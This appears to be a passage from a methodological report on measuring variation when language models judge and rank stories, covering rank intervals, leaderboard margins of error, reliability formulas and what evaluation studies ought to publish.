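| | Stories on which the three agree | Stories on which they split |
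|---|---|---|
| Share of the batch | 52% | 48% |
| Agreement between two of the three | 100% | 33% |
| Fourth reader's agreement with the majority | 79% | 68% |

All the stories are equally hard, and the three readers disagree on 48 percent of them purely by chance. On these split stories, the fourth reader seems to match the human consensus twice as well as the humans match one another. This is because the researcher chose the stories for low agreement among the three readers, without considering the fourth reader's verdicts. A model in the fourth reader's place would get the same misleadingly good result.

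*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in evaluations of software texts. On summaries of Java code whose three human ratings all differed, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.45, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.03. The researchers then put a human rater in the model's role and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The human judge's lead over the other raters was 0.48, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4-turbo under the same conditions. Summaries of Python code showed the same pattern, with a lead of 0.39 for the human and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo.

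Comparing a model with the median of several people also gives it an advantage, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to match. On contested descriptions of code changes, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six people was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the six. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were no better overall than the older judges on these tasks.

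The trap doesn't undermine Nakamura and colleagues' main result, because they used human answers to choose the ambiguous texts and then measured disagreement among models, which had no part in the choice. If all the texts had been equally hard, as in the example, the models would have disagreed as often on the ambiguous texts as on the others.

Chance disagreements among readers would fill the "contested" group with ordinary stories and hide a real overlap between the stories that divide readers and those that divide models. This is a serious problem for fiction, where readers' ratings are noisy. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from three readers' ratings of a story has a standard error as large as the true variance. With 20 readers, the standard error falls to about a third of the variance.

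No known study has compared the variance of readers' scores with the variance of models' scores story by story. Chhun and colleagues released their data, including repeated ratings from several models, so a first comparison needs no new experiment. It should compare stories with similar average ratings, because both people's and models' scores have less room to vary near either end of the scale. A clear correlation would be informative, but because each story had only three readers, a weak one could simply reflect the small sample.

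## When does a small change in score change the ranking?

A small change in one story's score can change the ranking if it is larger than the gap to the next story. Half a point is enough to reorder two stories that are a quarter of a point apart, but if a judge model takes ten points off every story in a session, the order stays the same. Competent stories tend to have small gaps between them. In Otsuka's study, for example, the mean scores of stories F, G and I were within 0.2 points of one another.

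A single score could change the ranking. Story A came ninth with a mean of 83.3 across 42 scores, one of which was 48. Without that score, its mean would be about 84.2 and it would come seventh. Stories E and H would each drop a place, although their own scores hadn't changed.

### How likely are two stories to swap?

Suppose story X has a higher average score than story Y. In any one session, the difference between their scores varies around the gap between their averages, and Y comes out ahead whenever the difference falls below zero. If the difference follows a normal distribution, then:

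**chance of a swap = Φ(−gap / standard deviation of the difference)**

If two stories' scores vary independently, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. For stories D and C, which averaged 86.6 and 86.1, that is 24.9 + 25.5 = 50.4, a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Their averages differ by 0.5 points, so the chance that C outscores D is Φ(−0.5/7.1) = Φ(−0.07), or 47 percent, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

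Averaging over *n* independent sessions divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*. To get the right order 95 percent of the time, the gap has to be 1.645 times this reduced standard deviation, which requires (1.645 × original standard deviation / gap)² sessions.

| Stories | Gap | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a swap in one session | Independent sessions for 95% |
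|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and C | 0.5 | 7.1 | 47% | about 550 |
| D and E | 2.9 | 7.8 | 36% | 20 |
| B and J | 7.8 | 11.4 | 25% | 6 |

B and J had the highest and lowest averages of the ten, yet the formula puts J ahead in a quarter of single sessions.

These figures assume the published gaps are the true ones. With 42 sessions, the gap between D and C has a standard error of at least 1.1 points, more than twice the gap, so the data don't show that D is better. If the true gap were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the number of sessions needed would rise from 550 to about 2,200.

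The formula also assumes that the two scores are unrelated. But a harsh session lowers both stories' scores, so the difference between them varies less than the formula assumes. If the scores of B and J were correlated at 0.5 across sessions, the chance of a swap would fall from 25 to 18 percent. The chance for D and C would hardly change, because their scores are so close.

C ranked ahead of D in 18 of the 42 sessions (43 percent) and J ranked ahead of B in 7 (17 percent), based on the approximate z-scores in Otsuka's appendix. The true counts may differ somewhat.

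### Why 550 sessions of six models would not be enough

Whether D or C ranked higher depended partly on the model. In the approximate z-scores, Notebook LM and Grok3 put D ahead in all seven of their sessions, and o3 put C ahead in all seven. Another hundred runs of o3 would put C ahead most of the time.

The 550 sessions would have to be independent, but sessions of the same model are not, because they share that model's preferences. If half the variance of the difference between D and C lies between models, which is probably a slight underestimate for this pair, that half adds 25.2 / 6 = 4.2 to the variance of a six-model panel's average difference, however many sessions each model runs. This is a standard deviation of about 2 points. The panel would have only about a 60 percent chance of putting D and C in the same order as a very large population of similar models would. Reaching 95 percent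 would take at least 270 models.

This limit doesn't apply to someone who cares only about these six models, because enough sessions would show which story the six score higher on average. But most people who publish a ranking of stories want it to hold beyond the models they used.

### What a forced order does

Suppose a model's scores for two stories average 85.1 and 85.0 across sessions, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The story with the higher average comes out ahead in 51 percent of sessions. If the prompt bans ties, as Otsuka's did, every session still ranks one story above the other, and the ranking looks the same as it would if the gap were ten points.

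Pairwise judging has the same problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each judge also scored the answers separately, from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall than the other. Both judges still regularly picked winners in the pairwise comparisons. Some of those choices may reflect real differences that the scores were too coarse to show, but a reader can't tell from a win alone whether the judge had a clear preference or almost none.

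In a forced ranking, each story's place also depends on the places of the others. The places of ten stories always add up to 55, so if one story climbs three places, the others must fall three in total. If a model ranked ten equal stories at random, any two stories' places would have a correlation of −1/9; with three stories, it would be −1/2. One session's ten scores are therefore not independent measurements, and when two stories compete for the same place, the swap formula may understate how often they switch.

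### Why middle places are less certain

A story in the middle of the ranking can move up or down, while the top story can only fall and the bottom one can only rise. Scores also tend to cluster around the middle, so a small change in score moves a story there past more of its neighbors than the same change would near the top or bottom.

Both effects appear in the ten-story averages. Story B would still be first if it lost a point, and story J would still be last if it gained one. Story F, tied for fourth, would rise to third with one more point or fall to sixth with one fewer.

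The top of the ranking can be as crowded as the middle when the best stories all score close to the practical maximum. A story with very unsteady scores can also have an uncertain rank wherever it falls.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of places that are consistent with the data for one item. Statisticians worked on this problem before language models, for league tables of institutions, as *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) recounts. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a simple method that compares every pair of items:

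- The best possible place for a story is 1 plus the number of stories that are reliably better.
- The worst possible place is the total number of stories minus the number that are reliably worse.

If two of ten stories are reliably better than story X and three are reliably worse, X's rank interval runs from 3 to 7. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair "unresolved" if the confidence interval for the difference contains zero. Unresolved pairs widen the rank interval. Because each story has many comparisons, some would look reliable by chance, so Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction. With nine comparisons, the strongest has to pass a test nine times stricter than usual, the next a test eight times stricter, and so on until one fails.

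For Otsuka's ten stories, the results of this method depend heavily on what counts as an independent observation. The first column of intervals uses the published means and variances and treats all 42 sessions as independent. The second uses the approximate z-scores and counts each model once.

| Story | Place by mean score | Interval, 42 sessions | Interval, 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1–7 | 1–10 |
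| D | 2 | 1–9 | 1–10 |
| I | 6 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| J | 10 | 7–10 | 1–10 |

With the six models as the units of analysis, the data can't rule out any rank for any of the ten stories. The clearest difference is B's lead over J, but its t-statistic is 3.5, and it would need to be about 4.7 to separate the two stories. A test with only six models is weak, so this result isn't evidence that the stories are equally good.

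*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found the same effect with far more data. The study ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When it treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, each model had a distinct rank. When it treated the 57 subjects as the units, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were identical in both analyses. The first analysis applies only to those questions and prompts, while the second also applies to new subjects.

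### Computing an interval by resampling

Resampling, or bootstrapping, avoids assuming a normal distribution. For a panel like Otsuka's, it could work like this:

1. Draw six models at random from the six, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each model drawn, draw seven of its sessions in the same way. Keep each session's ten scores together, because the ban on ties links them.
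3. Average the scores for each story and rank the stories.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of each story's places.

Resampling only sessions would wrongly treat Notebook LM's scores as perfectly certain, because its sessions are identical. Resampling models helps, but six models give only 462 possible combinations, and intervals from so few models tend to be too narrow.

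This plain version has a more serious flaw when items are equally good. If two stories tie for third, a valid interval must include both third and fourth place, but the resampled data tend to repeat any small lead one story had by chance in the original data. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, plain bootstrap intervals contained the true places only 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the method based on pairwise tests.

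The remedy is to resample the differences between stories instead of their ranks. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) builds bootstrap intervals for all the differences at once, then counts how many intervals lie entirely above or below zero. *csranks* (2024), a package for the statistics program R, does this kind of calculation for one item or all items together. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the package assumes normally distributed data and doesn't suit small samples, which would include a panel of six models.

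A difference can also be reliable but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, so that one item counts as better only if its lead is reliably larger than, say, 2 points. The researcher should choose the margin in advance or set it using a separate part of the data, because a margin chosen after seeing the ranking can produce almost any result.

### Which places does a creative-writing leaderboard separate?

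Arena (2026), a site where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one, published a creative-writing ranking of 318 models on March 3, 2026, based on 778,043 votes and with margins of error. Although the judges are people and the ranking compares models rather than single stories, a small change in score affects the order of close entries in the same way.

| Place | Rating | Range of places |
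|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1487 ± 18 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 1484 ± 9 | 1–6 |
| 10 | 1449 ± 6 | 5–20 |
| 54 | 1392 ± 9 | 29–79 |
| 317 | 932 ± 29 | 315–318 |

The 54th-place model has a much more precise rating than the 317th-place model, but its range covers 51 places instead of 4 because so many models have ratings near 1392. The second-place model has a narrower range than the first-place model because it had about five times as many votes.

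None of the 317 pairs of neighbors in the ranking is clearly separated, because the gap between their ratings is always smaller than their combined margin of error. If the two ratings are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. First and second place are 3 points apart, with a combined margin of about 20. The pairs closest to being separated are fifth and sixth place, with a gap of 17 and a combined margin of just under 20, and 309th and 310th, with a gap of 29 and a combined margin of 31. Models further apart in the ranking can be separated. For example, the first-place model's whole interval lies above that of the eighth, though not above that of the ninth, which had only 694 votes.

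Models next to each other in a ranking can be told apart when the gaps between their scores are larger. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals for 45 models from Arena's votes on all kinds of conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 44 points and was the only model whose interval included first place. But only 3 of the 44 pairs of neighboring models had intervals that didn't overlap.

By November, newer models had taken the top places in creative writing. Between Arena's November 20 and November 22 lists, three neighboring pairs in the top 15 swapped places: Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Wonder. None of those six ratings moved by more than a point, and the number of votes rose by only 0.4 percent, from about 1,502,000 to 1,508,000. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 4 points, the largest change in the top 15, and stayed first.

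Its lead over Gemini 4 Argon shrank from 9 points to 4. On the usual Elo scale, a 4-point lead means winning 50.6 percent of direct comparisons. The November lists show ratings without margins, but the smallest margin in March was ±6, and two models with that margin need to be about 8.5 points apart to be reliably ranked. By that standard, the data don't separate first place from second or third. The widest gap in the top 15 is the 14 points between fourth and fifth, which would be enough if both margins were below about ±10.

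Rankings by judge models have the same problem. Rajendhran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare stories by several models and by human writers, and published Elo ratings without margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 1468 and the human writers third with 1464. Qwen3.5-27B was 2 points ahead of Gemma 4 31B on that set of prompts, but 11 points behind on a different set with different criteria.

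## How should the variation be reported?

A ranking published without margins of error doesn't show whether a 2-point lead would hold in another run, and most studies that use judge models give readers too little information to tell. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, sampled 320 and had a language model record what each one disclosed. Among the 227 that used judge models to compare AI systems, 91 percent named the judge. Only 46 percent gave any measure of uncertainty, 16 percent controlled the order of presentation, and 20 percent mentioned whether the evaluation was repeated.

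The last figure is probably too high, because it includes papers that ran each comparison a second time only to swap the order. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers got 17 percent.

### What to publish

To separate a model's noise from disagreement between models, a reader needs:

- the exact version of each model, the provider that ran it and the dates of the sessions
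- the number of sessions per model, and how many replies were empty or unreadable
- the temperature and other settings, including any limit on the length of replies
- the full prompt, with the scale, the criteria and any ban on ties
- the order of the stories in each session, and how the researcher randomised it
- how the researcher checked that no reply was a stored copy of an earlier one
- every individual score, with its model, its session and any written comment

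The individual scores matter most, because a reader who has them can recalculate everything else.

Empty replies are on the list because they can remove a judge without anyone noticing. Some of Anand's judge models reasoned before answering, and they returned nothing when the length limit left room only for a score. In one part of the study, a judge failed so often that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 questions.

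Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of data collection to catch changes that a version name doesn't show. A researcher who scores stories over several months can do the same with a fixed set of stories, but the set has to be large enough to reveal a change. Sunkavalli calculated that scoring 20 essays with both the old and the new version would reveal four of the five version changes in that study at least 86 percent of the time, but that detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

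Published guidance covers much of this list. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge model, including which version they used and when, how they computed the final score and whether they present unaveraged results. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends randomising or balancing presentation order, reporting how much the order matters and publishing the full distribution of scores.

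Official guidance is more general. NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep the same graders and scoring guides throughout, check the graders for bias, and compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret the results.

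The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft of voluntary practices, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* is more relevant here. It warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty. As an alternative, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with mixed models, a statistical method that can split variance by source and estimate each item's difficulty.

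### A results table with one row per story

The main results table should have a row for each story. The table below shows four stories from an invented example in which six models scored 20 stories from 0 to 100 in five sessions each. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets.

| Story (invented) | Mean score | Between-model variance, raw | Within-model variance, raw | Between-model variance, z-scores | Within-model variance, z-scores |
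|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ferry" | 82 (80–84) | 4 (1–29) | 4 (2–8) | 0.07 (0.02–0.48) | 0.06 (0.04–0.12) |
| "Orchard" | 79 (71–87) | 59 (22–360) | 5 (3–10) | 0.90 (0.34–5.49) | 0.08 (0.05–0.15) |
| "Night Post" | 78 (74–82) | 2 (0–62) | 50 (30–97) | 0.03 (0–0.93) | 0.75 (0.46–1.45) |
| "Low Tide" | 61 (54–68) | 49 (18–300) | 6 (4–12) | 0.05 (0.01–0.40) | 0.10 (0.06–0.19) |

The scores for "Ferry" are steady. Scores for "Orchard" differ between models, and they still differ after conversion to z-scores, so differences in severity or spread can't be the reason. "Night Post" gets about the same average from every model, but any single session may be far from that average.

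"Low Tide" shows why the table should include both raw scores and z-scores. Its raw between-model variance is nearly as large as that of "Orchard", but almost none of that variance remains in the z-scores. The models all rate it among the weakest stories in the batch and differ only in how low a raw score they give it.

These variances use the *n* − 1 divisor, and the between-model columns have the session noise subtracted. If the scores are normally distributed, the within-model intervals, which have 6 × (5 − 1) = 24 degrees of freedom, run from about 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate. The between-model intervals are much wider because they use only six averages. More sessions would narrow them substantially only for "Night Post", where most of the variation between the six averages is session noise. The intervals for the means treat the six models as a sample from a larger group of similar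 models. If the study also ranks the stories, each row should include the story's rank interval.

### How many models, and how many sessions?

Suppose the aim is a dependable average score for each story. Let *S* be the variance between stories in their general standing, *I* the variance of the story-by-model interaction and *E* the variance of the session noise. If *m* models each run *r* sessions, a story's average contains *m* separate interactions, which leave a variance of *I*/*m*, and *mr* separate pieces of noise, which leave *E*/(*mr*). Severity drops out because every model scores every story, so it moves all the averages equally. Then:

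**reliability = *S* / (*S* + *I*/*m* + *E*/(*mr*))**

The table uses *S* = 10, *I* = 15 and *E* = 25.

| Design | Scores per story | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 session | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 model, 7 sessions | 7 | 0.35 |
| 7 models, 1 session each | 7 | 0.64 |
| 3 models, 7 sessions each | 21 | 0.62 |
| 7 models, 3 sessions each | 21 | 0.75 |

Three models that run seven sessions each do slightly worse than seven models that run one each, at three times the cost.

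With a single model, *m* is 1. As the number of sessions grows, *E*/*r* shrinks toward zero but *I* stays the same size, so the reliability approaches a ceiling:

**ceiling for one model = *S* / (*S* + *I*)**

Here the ceiling is 10 / 25 = 0.40. Someone who wants a reliability of 0.8, a common target, could use 16 models once each (16 scores per story), 10 models three times each (30 scores) or 7 models ten times each (70 scores).

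For a fixed number of scores, adding models always helps more than adding sessions in this formula. But with only one session per model, a researcher can't separate the interaction from the noise, and separating them is the main purpose of a report on variation. Three sessions per model is a reasonable minimum, but comparing the noise of individual stories takes more. A pilot study can supply rough values for *I* and *E*.

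The additional models must also differ from one another. Anand ran one model through two providers, and the two versions disagreed 1.4 to 5 percent as much as distinct models did. In a separate panel of five open models, judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, after Anand removed differences in how they used the scale.

The formula assumes that the researcher wants to know how other, similar models would score the stories. Kishore points out that if only the chosen models matter, their interaction counts as part of the result instead of as error. One model's seven sessions then have a reliability of (10 + 15) / (10 + 15 + 25/7) = 0.88. A report should state whether its scores are meant to show how that model rates stories or how similar models would, because they are an excellent guide to the first but a poor guide to the second.

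Researchers can vary the prompt's wording in the same way as the model. In Kishore's simulated data, one prompt and one model had a reliability of 0.74 in a single run and 0.78 over five runs. Two wordings and two models, with one run of each combination, reached 0.88 with only four scores per text. Real stories may have quite different variances.

Because *S* depends on the batch, Zhu recommends giving the spread of the items next to any reliability coefficient.

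### The smallest difference a panel can detect

A more practical figure is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two average scores that chance is unlikely to explain. Each average has an error variance of *I*/*m* + *E*/(*mr*), so the difference between two has twice that:

**minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × (*I*/*m* + *E*/(*mr*)))**

With the same values of *I* and *E*, it is 11.9 points for seven sessions of one model and 6.6 points for one session of each of seven models. The stories' general standings have a standard deviation of 3.2 points in this example, so about 14 percent of pairs of stories really differ by more than 6.6 points. The seven models could put the stories in a rough order, but they couldn't tell most pairs apart.

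The name slightly overstates the figure, because if two stories truly differ by exactly this amount, the measured gap will fall short of it about half the time. Detecting a true difference 80 percent of the time requires a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 1.96, which raises the figure from 6.6 points to 9.5.

Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference to reliability because it doesn't include *S*, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen items. In that study, the uncertainty in the minimum detectable difference was about 7 percent, while the uncertainty in *S* exceeded 100 percent.

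### What Anand measured

Anand used about 350,000 judgments to test how finely judge models can distinguish between chatbots. The 42 chatbots were 14 language models with three prompts each. Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5, three times each, on questions from three well-known benchmarks and a set that Anand chose because it separated chatbots well.

A chatbot answers many questions, so its formula has extra terms that shrink as the number of questions grows. A judge's lasting preference for a particular chatbot remains however many questions are asked, so the single-judge ceiling has the same form as the one above.

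| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 | 0.58 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 | 0.71 |
| Anand's own set | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 | 1.24 |

The last column is for one judge, one run and 30 questions, using variances from all nine judges, which included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate from another provider. Anand's main result uses only the six current models, and with those a single judge can pass 0.8 on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench the ceiling is 0.798, so a single judge falls just short however many questions it scores. There is always a ceiling, but whether it is low enough to matter depends on which judges the researcher would accept.

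With each benchmark's usual number of questions, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. Anand found 60 improvements in published papers that could be put on the same scale, and their median was 0.28 points. The fairest comparison is for the 17 from MT-Bench, which were all below that benchmark's threshold of 0.54. A single judge's scores couldn't establish these improvements, though they may still have been real. Most of the other 43 came from tests whose thresholds Anand never measured. The thresholds would probably be lower without the three weaker judges.

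### Which of these results hold only for pointwise scoring?

The low ceilings and the thresholds in points apply only to pointwise scoring, and they depend on the prompt. When Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own template, the share of variance due to real differences between chatbots rose from 4.8 to 8.4 percent, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The template also introduced a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, so it's unclear which change helped. A new story has no reference answer, so the gain for fiction could be smaller.

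With pairwise choice, the single-judge ceiling rose almost to 1. Four judges compared each of 12 chatbots with the same opponent, in both orders, and the ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. The formula for the ceiling still applies, and the ceiling was high because the interaction term was very small.

The bigger problem with pairwise choice is that coming first gives an average advantage of 8.6 points, which is more than the median improvement of 7 points in the 53 published win rates that Anand found. The advantage reached 25 points for one chatbot, and it doesn't cancel out when the order is fixed. Balancing the order removes this bias, but each win or loss still carries little information. One judge could detect only differences of at least 19 points with 30 questions and about 10 points with 500. Seventy percent of the published improvements were smaller than the minimum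 detectable difference for their benchmark's usual number of questions.

The ceiling of 0.986 is also no evidence that one judge is enough to compare two stories. It describes a chatbot's win rate over many questions, whereas two stories give a judge only one comparison. Judges can agree on which chatbot is better overall while disagreeing about particular answers.

### Averaging the scores or keeping them apart

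Averaging over judges makes scores steadier. When Anand combined judges into groups of two and three, disagreement between the groups typically fell to within 1 percent of the level the formula predicts.

Steadier averages are only somewhat more accurate, however. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, going from 1 judge and 10 articles to 9 judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the largest panel.

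An average also hides whether the models agreed. A story that gets 80 from all six models has the same average as one that gets 70 from three and 90 from the others. Someone who has to cut a thousand submissions to fifty can reasonably use the average and treat the disagreement as a margin of error. But an editor looking for a story that some readers will love would want to know which stories divided the models, and so would anyone studying why judges disagree. Publishing the individual scores with the average serves all of these people and takes almost no extra work once the scores exist.

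Grouping stories by how much the judges agreed helps when there are hundreds of them, because nobody will read every row. He et al. recommend this for tests of judge models, with groups based on human ratings. They would report each group's size and results, keep contested items for human review and publish every rater's scores. They also propose a summary score that gives contested items less weight. In their example on a 1-to-5 scale, an item that three people rate 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, while one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero. This weighting makes sense for testing whether a judge matches people, but in a study of fiction it would discard the stories that divide readers most.

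As with human raters, grouping stories by how much the models disagree exaggerates the differences between stories if researchers use the same scores to form the groups and to describe them. He and colleagues avoid this by using one set of raters to sort the items and another to measure agreement. With six models, a researcher could sort the stories by the disagreement among three and report the disagreement among the other three.

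The contested group is a good place to spend money on human readers, at least if findings about political texts also apply to stories. Nakamura and colleagues had specialists with doctorates label 40 political texts from two studies. Language models had disagreed little on half of the texts and a lot on the other half. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the first half and 60 percent on the second.

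### Ranges for stories with more than one reading

Averaging is harder to defend when the scores differ because the story supports two readings. In the earlier ghost-story example, the two readings scored 84 and 74, and 70 percent of sessions chose the first, which gives an average of 81. But the 70 percent depends on which models are on the panel. A different panel could score each reading as this one did and still average 77 if fewer of its sessions chose the first.

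Nakamura and colleagues argue that averaging over defensible readings creates a new quantity that depends on how much weight each reading gets. They propose reporting bounds instead. For yes-or-no labels, the researcher calculates the result twice, once with every ambiguous text set to "no" and once with all of them set to "yes", and reports the range. The method also works for scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. If one story in ten is ambiguous and could defensibly score anything from 0 to 100, the bounds on the batch's average are 10 points apart, which is too wide to be much use. If its defensible scores run only from 74 to 84, the bounds are 1 point apart.

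They tried this on a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The researchers read 200 of 4,525 passages from speeches, judged 24 of them ambiguous, and used disagreement among seven models to estimate the ambiguity of the rest. Methods that gave each passage a single label produced precise results. But different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse an estimated effect, so a group of countries that seemed more likely to use security language could turn out to be less likely to use it.

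Someone still has to decide which texts are ambiguous. Marking a clear text as ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, while missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative remains. High variance alone doesn't justify marking a story as ambiguous, so the researcher would have to read it, or ask other readers what happens in it, before replacing its average with a range.
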